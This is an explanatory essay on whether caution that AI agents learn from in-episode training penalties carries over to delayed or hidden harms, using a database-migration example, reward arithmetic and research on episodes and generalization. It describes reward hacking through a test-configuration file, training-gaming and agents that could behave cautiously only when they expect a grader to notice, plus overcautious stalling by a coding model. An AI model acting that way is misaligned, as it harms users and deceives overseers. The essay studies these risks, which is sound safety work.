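# Whether caution learned from in-episode penalties generalizes to unobserved delayed harms

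## Episodes, penalties and the harms that training never scores

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the agent does damage during the attempt, developers can lower its score, which is called an in-episode penalty. This penalty can only cover harm that has already happened and that the grader has detected by the time it sets the score. A lot of serious harm happens later or goes unobserved. For example, a security hole may sit in a program for a year before an intruder finds it. It is an open question in AI safety whether an agent that learns caution from penalties for early, visible harms will also avoid causing delayed or hidden ones.

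### How an agent learns from a score

These agents run on language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A surrounding program carries out some of that text as commands and feeds the results back to the model. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe environments and tasks. An environment determines which actions the model can take and what effects they have. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which may be a set of automated tests or a second language model that marks against a list of criteria.

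A coding agent might be told to repair a fault in a real program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a loop in which the agent issues a command, reads the output, and repeats this until it submits. The reward is 1 if the program's tests pass and 0 if they do not. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write the attempt as a sequence τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action and each o is what the environment returned. The attempt ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns. Tests then check the state of the environment, but not how the agent produced it.

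The update comes next. In a common method, group-relative policy optimization, the agent attempts the same task n times, and the training software gives attempt i the weight

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε),

where R_i is that attempt's reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Take eight attempts of which two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

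Because the reward belongs to the whole attempt, the update adjusts every turn in the same way, as Su and colleagues note, including turns that had nothing to do with the result. Attempts are compared only within their group, so if all eight score the same, every weight is zero and nothing changes. The agent therefore learns from a penalty only when some attempts in the group incurred it and others did not. The update also applies only to the agent's own tokens. The environment's replies enter the context, but training does not reward the agent for predicting them, so it practices foreseeing what a command will do only indirectly, by learning to choose commands that score better.

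Even within a single attempt, sparse or late rewards make it hard to tell from the final outcome which action was responsible, as *SERO* (2026) points out. Some developers therefore target penalties more narrowly. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), training applies a deduction to the particular message that contains a procedural error, separately from the judgment of whether the agent solved the task.

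### The skipped backup check

Suppose a coding agent has to move an online shop's customer records into a new table layout, and its last step deletes the old tables. Before deleting them, it can take twenty minutes to check that last night's backup restores, or it can skip the check to finish sooner. Usually the backup works and the migration script has no faults, so skipping the check does no harm. Occasionally the backup and the script both fail, and the shop permanently loses customers' addresses.

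Skipping the check can earn an agent more reward under rules that developers use. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a fix that passes all the tests earns 1, but a coefficient reduces that reward if the attempt hits a limit on time, steps or tokens. An agent that spends twenty minutes on the check and overruns gets less for the same working code. The tests for the new layout give the same result whether or not the agent does the check. *RLVP* (2026) calls requirements of this type, such as verifying a precondition before acting, outcome-neutral rules.

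The loss of the addresses could play out in three ways. In the first, a scheduled job that prints shipping labels fails ten minutes after the deletion, while the agent is still working, and the grader deducts a point. In the second, the agent submits its work, the tests pass, and training uses the score to update the agent. The shop discovers the missing addresses three weeks later, when it prints its quarterly statements. In the third, the addresses belong to an archive of closed accounts. They disappear well before grading, but no test reads the archive.

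Something close to the first version exists in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding model whose predecessors tended to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them during that attempt. This rewards restraint, whereas the shop example penalizes damage, but both count only what happens during the attempt.

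The other two versions describe how a good deal of coding training is built. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to supply coding agents with sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. The system created 3.1 million of them for 122 training runs in two weeks. When an agent stops, the training software extracts a patch (the list of changes to the program's files) and applies it in a fresh sandbox. The software runs tests there to produce the reward, then releases both sandboxes. If the agent had wiped a database in its own sandbox, outside the program's files, the patch would not show it, and no machine would remain on which harm could appear three weeks later. There are good reasons for strict grading. Yan and colleagues report that an earlier agent used a test-configuration file to get round the tests, which is a case of reward hacking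 (getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose). The extraction step now leaves such files out.

Tests also miss problems in the patch itself. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed code changes that an automated grader had marked correct, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed. A rejected change is not necessarily harmful, so the figure shows how often code that passes tests fails to satisfy maintainers, and is weak evidence of how often unscored damage occurs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate websites, is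 more directly relevant. It explains that a marking scheme written in advance cannot list every way a task can go wrong, so catching unrequested side effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart, takes a separate pass over the whole record of what the agent did.

### Two meanings of "episode"

So far an "attempt" has run from the instruction to the submission. Most people would call that an episode, but this question requires a more precise definition. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers have decided to reward at its end, such as a game of chess, a conversation or a coding task. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. It includes exactly those consequences that can occur and then alter the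 update to the model.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users, who usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. A user's complaint forty minutes after an edit affects the reward, so the incentivized episode extends at least to that complaint, even though someone watching Composer work would say the episode ended when it delivered the edit.

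Carlsmith describes a small game in which, each day, an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode, but if training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Carlsmith cites experiments with simple agents by Krueger and colleagues (2020), in which ordinary policy-gradient training (the family that includes the group-relative method above) taught agents to take the point. The experiments also tested Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. In some set-ups it produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time, even though it nominally ignored rewards from later days. Carlsmith calls his understanding of the mechanics hazy, and he advises examining the particular training process and experimenting before assuming where its episodes end.

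From here on, "episode" means the incentivized episode. It limits which consequences training can directly reward or penalize, but it does not determine what the agent ends up caring about. In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes or to want coins for all time, and either goal could earn the same reward.

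### Three things the agent might have learned

Once the agent in the label-printing example has lost enough points for failed jobs, it runs the backup check every time. At least three different lessons would produce that behaviour.

- Specific avoidance: the agent avoids the kinds of action or harm that brought penalties, and no others.
- Score-based caution: the agent avoids whatever it predicts will lower its reward.
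- General caution: the agent anticipates harmful consequences and avoids them whether or not they can affect its reward.

Score-based caution is closely related to what Carlsmith calls training-gaming, in which a model understands the process that trains it and aims for reward on the episode. Nobody could tell the three apart by watching the model on the original task, but they lead to different behavior in new cases, such as when the model is tempted to run a test script that sends real emails to the shop's customers.

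| New case | Specific avoidance | Score-based caution | General caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the backup check; loss appears after grading | Avoids it | Goes ahead | Avoids it |
| Emailing real customers; the grader deducts for it | Goes ahead | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Emailing real customers; complaints come after grading | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Avoids it |

No real agent would fit the table neatly. The entries for score-based caution assume that the agent can tell what the grader will catch. Those for specific avoidance depend on how broad a "kind" is, since the agent might have learned never to skip backup checks or never to lose database rows, which are different habits. A real agent could also have a mixture of the dispositions in the table.

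Learned caution could also go too far, with the model refusing, stalling or passing up good options because any risk looks like too much. Jackson and colleagues found Composer putting off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because their reward did not punish the model for code it had not written. They write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had not changed the reward. The questions looked like prudence, but Jackson and colleagues attribute them to the reward. The behaviour alone would not show whether Composer was predicting its score or had just picked up a habit that scored well.

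### Five ways a new harm can differ

An agent in use will meet harms that do not match the penalized ones, and the mismatch can lie along several lines.

- Kind. Training penalized lost records; the new harm is a leaked password.
- Delay. The label job failed ten minutes after the deletion; the new failure takes six hours.
- Position relative to the episode's end. The penalized loss occurred while it could still change the reward; the new one occurs when it no longer can.
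- Visibility to the grader. The tests covered the live customer table; they do not cover the archive.
- Size. The agent lost a few hundred rows of a practice copy; now it could lose every record that a hospital holds.

A harm's delay is separate from its position inside or outside the episode. Suppose an episode lasts thirty minutes. If the agent deletes the tables at minute 5 and the damage shows at minute 25, the harm falls inside the episode despite the twenty-minute delay. If it deletes them at minute 29 and the damage shows at minute 31, the harm falls outside, though the delay is only two minutes. An agent could therefore be very good at foreseeing slow consequences within an episode and still give no weight to quick ones just past the end. Visibility is separate from both delay and position, since the archive loss happens early and is never scored.

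How far an experiment answers this question depends on which of the five it varied. A study that penalizes one sort of destructive command and then tests the agent on another has varied the kind of harm. If the test harms are as prompt and as visible to the grader as the training harms, the result applies to the kind of harm but not to the other four. The studies that follow differ a good deal in what they varied, and two that seem to disagree have often varied different things.

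### Why longer episodes help but never reach everything

An obvious remedy is to make episodes longer. Waiting an hour to grade would count the failure of the label job, and waiting a month would also count the quarterly statements. Episodes have already grown longer. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Alibaba in which one attempt at a software project can take hours, with hundreds of exchanges between model and environment and around a million tokens of text. More harms fit inside an episode of that length than inside a five-minute one.

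The delays add up quickly, however. The group-relative update needs a score for every attempt in the group, so one slow attempt can hold up the rest, and Wang and colleagues built much of their system to keep expensive processors from standing idle during such waits. Their largest model improved over 48 training steps. If each step had to wait three weeks for the shop's statements, running all 48 one after another would take 144 weeks, or nearly three years. Overlapping the steps would shorten this, but then each update would draw on attempts by an older version of the agent. Carlsmith likewise argues that there isn't enough time to train a model on a company's yearly profit by waiting a year for each result.

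Longer episodes would not remove the boundary either. A model trained on month-long episodes gets no direct pressure from what happens in the second month. An episode can last no longer than the training run itself, and a run from January to July cannot respond to anything that happens in August. Longer episodes also add no penalty for damage to the archive that no test reads. In *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, Garg (2026), a co-founder of a company that works on training environments, argues that longer tasks make useful training only if the agent's decisions in them have consequences and someone can verify the outcomes.

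Developers can partly avoid the wait. A simulated shop can run through a quarter in a few minutes, although only the harms its builders thought to simulate will occur there. Or a reviewer can read the record of the attempt, notice the skipped check, and deduct a point before anything has gone wrong. Carlsmith excludes such predicted consequences from his definition of the incentivized episode, but grants that using them is a way to train for long-term results with short episodes. The reward then depends on the reviewer's forecast, so it misses harms the reviewer doesn't predict. In Carlsmith's example, the evaluator can tell that a model's conduct will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to other people.

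## What a penalty inside the episode rewards, in numbers

A few invented numbers show how the update affects caution in the shop migration. Suppose the backup and the script are both faulty, so an agent that skips the check always loses customers' addresses. An agent that runs the check, replaces the bad backup and then finishes the migration earns a reward of 1.0. An agent that skips the check earns 1.1, because the developers give a small bonus for speed. If the grader notices the missing addresses, it deducts 1.0. This kind of bonus is realistic. *RLVP* reports that breaking outcome-neutral rules often raises an agent's apparent success, because shortcuts tend to finish a task sooner.

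### The same four attempts, scored early and late

In this example, the agent attempts the migration four times, running the check in two attempts and skipping it in the other two. The group-relative update weights each attempt by its advantage, which in the figures below is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward. Division by the standard deviation comes later.

| When the loss appears | Careful reward | Shortcut reward | Group mean | Careful advantage | Shortcut advantage |
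|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the episode | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| After the episode | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

In the top row, the penalty works as intended, and the agent becomes more likely to run the check. In the bottom row, training has no information about the loss, which appears three weeks later. The careful attempts score below the group's mean because they took longer, so training makes the check less likely. This effect is much weaker than the one in the top row.

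Training discourages caution here only because checking forfeits some of the speed bonus. Without that bonus, all four late-harm attempts would earn 1.0, every advantage would be zero, and training would leave the habit of checking unchanged. Any speed bonus makes training discourage the check whenever the harm it prevents would come too late to be penalized.

An agent that already runs the check every time keeps its caution for a while, because four identical rewards also produce four zeros. But these agents choose their actions with some randomness. If the agent skips the check once in a hundred attempts, about 4% of groups of four will contain at least one shortcut. In a late-harm group with one shortcut and three careful attempts, the shortcut gets +0.075 and each careful attempt gets −0.025. Caution from earlier training would therefore weaken slowly at first, then faster as shortcuts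 became more common.

### How often the harm has to arrive in time

Real training mixes tasks. Let p be the share of tasks in which the loss appears before grading, and suppose that the agent can't tell which sort of task it has. The average advantage of a careful attempt is then

0.45p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05,

which is positive when p is above 10%. Average rewards give the same answer. An agent that always checks earns 1.0, and one that never checks earns 1.1 − p, so the two are level at p = 0.1.

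The other 90% of tasks need not contain any harm. The grader gives the shortcut 1.1 whether the backup is sound or the loss appears three weeks later. Most backups work, so well under 10% of a realistic set of migrations might incur the penalty unless the developers planted faults.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result a good deal. In the shop example, the standard deviation is 0.45 when the loss comes early and 0.05 when it comes late, so after division the careful attempts get +1 in the early case and −1 in the late case. If the loss comes early with probability p, their average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 50%.

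Suppose the loss appears before the episode ends in 30% of tasks. An agent that always checks would earn 1.0 on average and one that never checks would earn 0.8. Training with divided advantages would still make the agent check less, because the division removes the information that an early loss lowers the reward nine times as much as the saved time raises it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point about groups of two attempts, where division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. In the shop example, this is true for groups of any size if all the shortcuts in a group earn the same reward.

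This is a problem for a developer who tries to make up for rare detection with harsher penalties. Raising the deduction from 1.0 to 100 lowers the raw break-even share from 10% to 0.1%, but the break-even share after division stays at 50%. Likewise, a speed bonus of 0.001 discourages caution as much as a bonus of 0.1, as long as the bonus is much larger than the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

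The 50% figure assumes that harm is a fixed feature of the task, so either all the shortcuts in a group cause it or none do. If chance instead determines the harm separately for each attempt, a group might contain two careful attempts that score 1.0, one shortcut that scores 0.1 and one that scores 1.1. The mean is then 0.8, the standard deviation is about 0.41, and each careful attempt gets about +0.49. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the break-even chance of harm is about 38% for a group of two careful attempts and two shortcuts, and it falls toward 10% as groups grow. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore does the most damage when the harm reliably shows up in some tasks and reliably stays hidden in others, which is roughly how one would expect early and late harms to be distributed.

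Researchers have found a related distortion when they train models to make forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the division pushes models toward overconfident predictions of chance events, while advantages computed without it are approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast world events, omits the division and gives a more general condition. The division leaves the training target unchanged only if the scores have the same spread under every outcome, and the shop's spreads of 0.45 and 0.05 are far from equal. *RLVP* describes the division as common, but some developers omit it, so neither break-even share applies to all training.

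Both shares also assume that the agent can't tell the cases apart, but often it could. For example, the shop's server might hold a schedule that shows whether any job will read the customer table in the next hour. The agent could then learn to check only when a job is due. If the loss arrives in time in 30% of tasks, this agent earns 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.07 on average, compared with 1.0 for one that always checks. Training makes checking more likely in groups with a job due and less likely in the others, whatever the share and whether or not the software divides. A more capable agent would presumably be better at spotting such cues, so blanket caution learned early in training could be replaced by selective caution later.

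### Discounting and the end of an episode

So far a loss has counted in full if it arrived before grading. Many forms of reinforcement learning instead give later rewards less weight, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1.0 that arrives 300 steps after the deletion has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, when the agent decides. If the speed bonus of 0.1 for skipping the check arrives immediately, it outweighs the loss, even though the loss falls inside the episode. This happens whenever the loss arrives more than about 229 steps after the deletion. With γ = 0.999, the loss at 300 steps would have a weight of about 0.74 and would outweigh the bonus.

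Language-model training with group-relative methods normally doesn't discount later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method assigns every token in an answer the same value, where a standard value function would use discounted rewards. A loss ten hours after the deletion therefore lowers the score as much as a loss ten minutes after it, if both come before grading. This is good for teaching an agent about slow harms within a long episode, but a harm that comes after grading doesn't lower the score at all.

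Robotics and game-playing researchers faced the problem of how to treat the end of an episode long before language-model agents existed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that end at the time limit from tasks that would continue but that developers cut short only to give the agent more varied experience. In the first case, the agent's inputs should include the remaining time.

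Their "Last Moment" problem shows how an agent behaves when nothing after the limit counts. The agent begins in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, where it receives a penalty of 1 at every step. In an episode of ten steps, an agent that jumps on the first step gains 1 and then loses 9. The best plan is to wait nine steps and jump on the tenth, because the episode then ends before any penalty in B. In a simulated hopping task, agents with a clock learned to throw themselves forward as time ran out. This added distance but would have made them fall had the simulation continued.

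Where the task would really go on, Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping. The agent keeps a learned estimate v(s) of the total future reward from each state s. When the time limit T cuts an episode short, the software adds the estimate for the state in which the episode stopped:

v(s) = expected value of [rewards from time t up to T + γ^(T−t) · v(state at T)].

In the Last Moment problem with γ = 0.99, an agent stuck in B loses 1 at every step, so the value of B is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. With this method, a jump on the final step is worth 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98 instead of 1, so the agent stays in A. On the hopping task, an agent that used the method and trained only on 200-step episodes went on to hop for at least a million steps.

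However, bootstrapping can account for a penalty beyond the end of an episode only if the agent has received that penalty in training. The agent can learn that B is worth −100 only if it has spent time in B before an episode ended. If every jump in training came on the last step, the agent would have no data showing that B loses points. In the shop example, suppose the agent deletes the tables at minute 5 in some attempts and loses a point at minute 25. It can then learn a low value for the state "old tables gone, backup unchecked", and bootstrapping will apply that value to a deletion at minute 29 as well. But no attempt lasts three weeks, so no estimate includes the failure of the quarterly statements. Nor can any estimate include the loss of the archive, which never lowered a score.

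The coding agents described so far pose two further obstacles to Pardo and colleagues' rule, which adds the value estimate when a task times out but not when it genuinely ends. First, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, notes that the group-relative method drops the separate value network, so the software has no estimate to add. Second, an agent that submits its work ends the task itself, which looks like a genuine end even though the shop stays open.

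### Four tests that separate the three lessons

In the most favourable training setup, the loss appears before grading in every task, and the agent learns to run the check every time. Specific avoidance, score-based caution and general caution would all produce this behaviour and earn 1.0, so the reward does not favour one over another.

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces. In a kitchen with a vase in the way, nothing in its training data shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut also describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the right-hand wall,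 because going right had earned just as much in training as pursuing the coin, which was what the reward was for.

The table below extends the earlier comparison of the three lessons to two more harms, one of them hidden from the grader. An agent passes a test if it avoids the harm.

| Test | Example | Specific avoidance | Score-based caution | General caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of harm, inside the episode | A test script emails real customers, and the grader deducts for it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
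| Known kind, after the episode ends | The skipped check loses addresses, and the shop finds out three weeks later | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| New kind, after the episode ends | A debugging setting left switched on exposes passwords the following month | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| New kind, hidden from the grader | The agent copies customer records to a public folder that no test reads | Fails | Fails | Passes |

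The second test is the easiest to misinterpret. An agent with specific avoidance passes it because it checks backups out of habit, regardless of when the loss appears. An experimenter who ran only this test would see the agent guarding against a harm that could never affect its score, and might well credit it with foresight. An agent with score-based caution fails the test, even though its caution involves more foresight than the habit does.

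An agent without general caution could still pass both of the first two tests if it checks backups out of habit and avoids the emails because it expects a deduction. It would fail the third and fourth tests, so those two are the most informative, but they need careful design. An agent that wrongly believes the grader can read the public folder may leave the records alone to protect its score. An agent with general caution could also fail because it didn't realise what the debugging setting would do.

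The three lessons no longer produce equal reward once some training tasks have late losses. In the earlier mixture, the loss arrives in time to affect the score in 30% of tasks, and a schedule reveals which ones. Specific avoidance and general caution both lead the agent to check every time, for an average reward of 1.0. Score-based caution leads it to check only when the loss would affect the score, for an average of 1.07. In this example, reward alone favours score-based caution, and general caution would need support from something else, such as what the model learned before this training.

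### What an agent can learn by asking for help

In all of these calculations, the agent learns to check only because some attempts skip the check and lose the addresses. Those losses are harmless in a sandbox but would be unacceptable if the agent were learning on a hospital's only copy of its records. A small body of theory is about what an agent can learn when some mistakes are irreversible.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way back from either. An agent that learns only by trying things has to guess, so any guarantee of good performance needs an extra assumption. The paper assumes that the agent can ask a mentor for help.

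Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set out the simpler version of the model in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action's payoff, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps gets through all of them only about 37% of the time. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's choices.

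The agent also needs some way to apply advice to new situations. The assumption here, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that there is a number L such that

|payoff in x of the mentor's action for x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

If L is 0.1 and the new situation is 0.2 away from one where the mentor gave advice, reusing the advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02. In a very different situation, the advice might be worthless.

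These assumptions are still not enough. Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their proof divides possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so advice about one doesn't help with the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice on most sections and has to guess.

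The guarantee requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated in one place. Both dimensions measure how hard a class is to learn. The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method, but before acting it looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor took the proposed action, and asks for help if that situation is too far away. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero.

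The 2025 paper extends this to an agent that must also earn reward, in a world with irreversible changes and no resets. Its shortfall against the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With constant factors left out, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this barely improves on always asking when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has. But their agent starts with no knowledge, and they expect that some initial data could improve the bounds considerably. A language model has already read about harms such as lost databases, so it starts with more knowledge than the theorem assumes.

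The agent in this work copies a mentor and learns nothing from penalties. This matters for delayed harms because the mentor's caution may rest on things the agent has never experienced. The guarantee holds for any payoffs that satisfy local generalization, so it should not matter whether the damage from a bad action appears in ten minutes or three weeks. A mentor who checks backups because of what once happened to the quarterly statements can pass on the habit without anyone losing an address. But the guarantee depends on how good the mentor is, and an agent whose mentor ignores the archive will learn to ignore it too.

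The model explicitly leaves out learning from harm that is bad but survivable, as when someone with serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. In-episode penalties are meant to work in much the same way. Plaut lists "close calls" among the open problems and explains that the existing mathematics handles them badly. It assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes, but a near miss and a crash are similar situations with very different outcomes.

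*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) comes closest to a theory of learning from penalties alone. Its agent has no mentor. In each situation, the agent can abstain for a reward of exactly 0, or commit to a policy it has already learned, for a reward that is at most 1 and may be hugely negative. It sees the reward, with some noise, only if it commits. Committing is worthwhile in the most familiar situation, and the reward can fall only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. For example, if the reward is 1 in the most familiar situation and can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, then a situation one unit away gives a reward of at least 0.5, while one 100 units away could give a reward as low as −49.

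The agent can therefore risk experimenting in familiar situations. The algorithm commits in these until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful, and abstains in unfamiliar ones. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average shortfall against the best possible policy shrinks to zero. Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the first experiment might be ruinous and an agent that always abstains learns nothing.

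These theorems cover the worst-case behavior of purpose-built algorithms, so we can't use them to predict what a language model will learn from group-relative training. They do show which assumptions have been used so far to prove a guarantee from penalties alone. Liaw and Plaut's agent needs a safe way to abstain, harm that grows gradually with unfamiliarity, and a reward signal that includes the harm. The last condition fails when the loss from skipping a backup check comes too late to be included in the reward. The agent would skip the check, receive a reward of 1.1, and treat that as evidence that skipping is safe.

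## Arguments over which kind of caution is learned

Specific avoidance, score-based caution and general caution can all earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which one an agent learns. Much of the debate is about inductive bias, a training method's tendency to reach some solutions more readily than others that score just as well. In the gold-coin example, a method that favours simple solutions might produce the goal that has no time limit. Carlsmith adds that this simpler goal could earn slightly more reward if it left the model more capacity for collecting coins. Nobody can calculate these biases for a large language model, so the arguments are informal.

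### One broad rule or many narrow ones

A language model has already trained on an enormous amount of human writing before the penalties begin. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues that models therefore learn concepts such as harmlessness and honesty very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations. By contrast, he argues, natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. In the shop migration, a penalty for lost addresses might only need to teach the agent to apply a concept of harm it already has when choosing actions. The agent would then also avoid emailing real customers, even though it had never been penalized for doing so.

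Carlsmith grants that a model can know what harm is without caring about it. Another difficulty is that human writing is also full of exams, audits and inspections, so the model starts with a concept of losing marks as well as a concept of harm. A penalty could teach it to avoid losing marks rather than to avoid causing harm.

Penalizing many kinds of harm should at least make narrow habits less likely. Suppose each narrow habit takes up 10 units of a model's capacity, and connecting the general concept of harm to action takes 100. Narrow habits for three kinds of harm would take only 30 units. For fifty kinds they would take 500, and a training method that favours simplicity would tend toward the broad rule. These numbers are invented, but *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of two well-known arguments for AI catastrophe, describes the preference for simplicity as a standard partial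 explanation of why neural networks cope with tasks they never trained on.

"Avoid whatever the grader will deduct for" is a single rule, just as "avoid causing harm" is, and it takes no more capacity to store when developers penalize fifty harms than when they penalize three. It may require an extra ability to predict what the grader will detect, but a capable agent probably has most of that ability already. Penalizing many kinds of harm therefore makes it less likely that the agent learns only to avoid those specific harms, but gives little reason to expect that it learns to avoid harm in general rather than to avoid deductions.

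Models in use also provide some evidence. Carlsmith thinks that fairly basic training on human feedback has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that people worried about AI often count the failures as evidence and ignore the successes. That seems fair, but most of those successes involve new requests and new subjects. They support the idea that caution spreads to new kinds of harm, and are much weaker evidence about whether it extends to harms that no grader could have seen.

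### Whether foresight stops at the boundary

General caution has to extend past the end of the episode, and one argument is that it will by default, because "avoid losing addresses" is a shorter rule than "avoid losing addresses until grading, and ignore them afterwards". *Two Tales of AI Takeover* collects versions of this argument from Evan Hubinger and other AI safety researchers, who treat a time limit as an extra constraint that a network would have to represent. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve a math problem. It may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and the time limit does not by itself make that goal expire after five minutes.

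The agent may also have no good way to represent the episode's boundary. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from "model time", which might be measured in simulation steps, tokens or keystrokes. The two can diverge when training pauses, or when a user takes a day to reply. In the shop, a coding agent might learn that it has about 200 commands. The quarterly statements fail three weeks after the agent submits its work, but it issues no commands in that period, so in model time the failure comes almost immediately. Carlsmith thinks this sort of mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, since a goal confined to the episode has to track calendar time in some form.

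A related argument supposes that the agent has learned to discount losses within an episode by γ = 0.999 per step. It deletes the tables at step 400, the episode ends at step 500, and the loss would come at step 600. If the agent applies the same discount after the episode ends, it gives the loss a weight of 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. It gives the loss zero weight if it counts only what happens before the episode ends. That requires knowing where the episode ends, so applying the same discount throughout seems the more natural habit, especially in real-world tasks where the agent's actions plainly go on having effects.

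This argument is weaker than it appears for current language-model agents. Group-relative training normally applies no discount, so there may be no fixed rate for the agent to carry forward. The argument also requires that the agent either can't tell where the episode ends or has no reason to exploit the ending. Neither was true of the hoppers that Pardo and colleagues gave a clock.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues instead that an agent can pursue a consequence beyond the episode without a standing concern for the future. If a user asks an assistant to make sure they are on time for a meeting next Thursday, the assistant may set reminders and choose a sensible hour. When its next task is to investigate a scientific question, it gives no weight to the meeting, because that goal came from the earlier prompt and ended with it. Across tasks, the assistant keeps only a way of choosing actions,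 such as doing what the user asked while being helpful, harmless and honest.

If caution works like this, the shop agent might protect the quarterly statements because a request to migrate customer records obviously includes keeping them. It could still ignore a delayed harm to someone the request doesn't mention, such as a neighbouring business that shares the server. An experimenter who tested only for harms to the user could mistake this limited long-range caution for the general kind.

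### Why caution might stay narrow

The first argument for the narrower lessons is that an agent can use cues to check only when a loss would count. A sandbox often looks different from a working shop, tests have recognisable names, and a task may come with a time limit. The server's schedule was a similar cue in the earlier mixture of tasks.

Such an agent would still be cautious if it doubted the cues. Given the shop's break-even point, an agent that cares only about its score should run the check whenever it thinks the chance of a deduction is above 10%. If it is 80% sure that nobody will notice, it runs the check, just as an agent that cares about the customers would, but if it is 95% sure, it skips the check. Some of the caution in today's agents could therefore come from uncertainty about the grader, and would disappear as they became better at recognising when they are unobserved.

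It isn't obvious, though, what a score-focused agent would do where there is no score. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out that "reward" has a clear meaning only inside the training process. The essay describes an agent that seeks reward where reward is well defined and otherwise acts in ways similar to those that earned reward before. Such an agent would skip the check in a training task if it saw that the loss would come too late to affect its score, but might run the check in a real shop out of habit. The earlier prediction that score-based caution ignores late harms therefore applies best when the agent still believes it is being scored.

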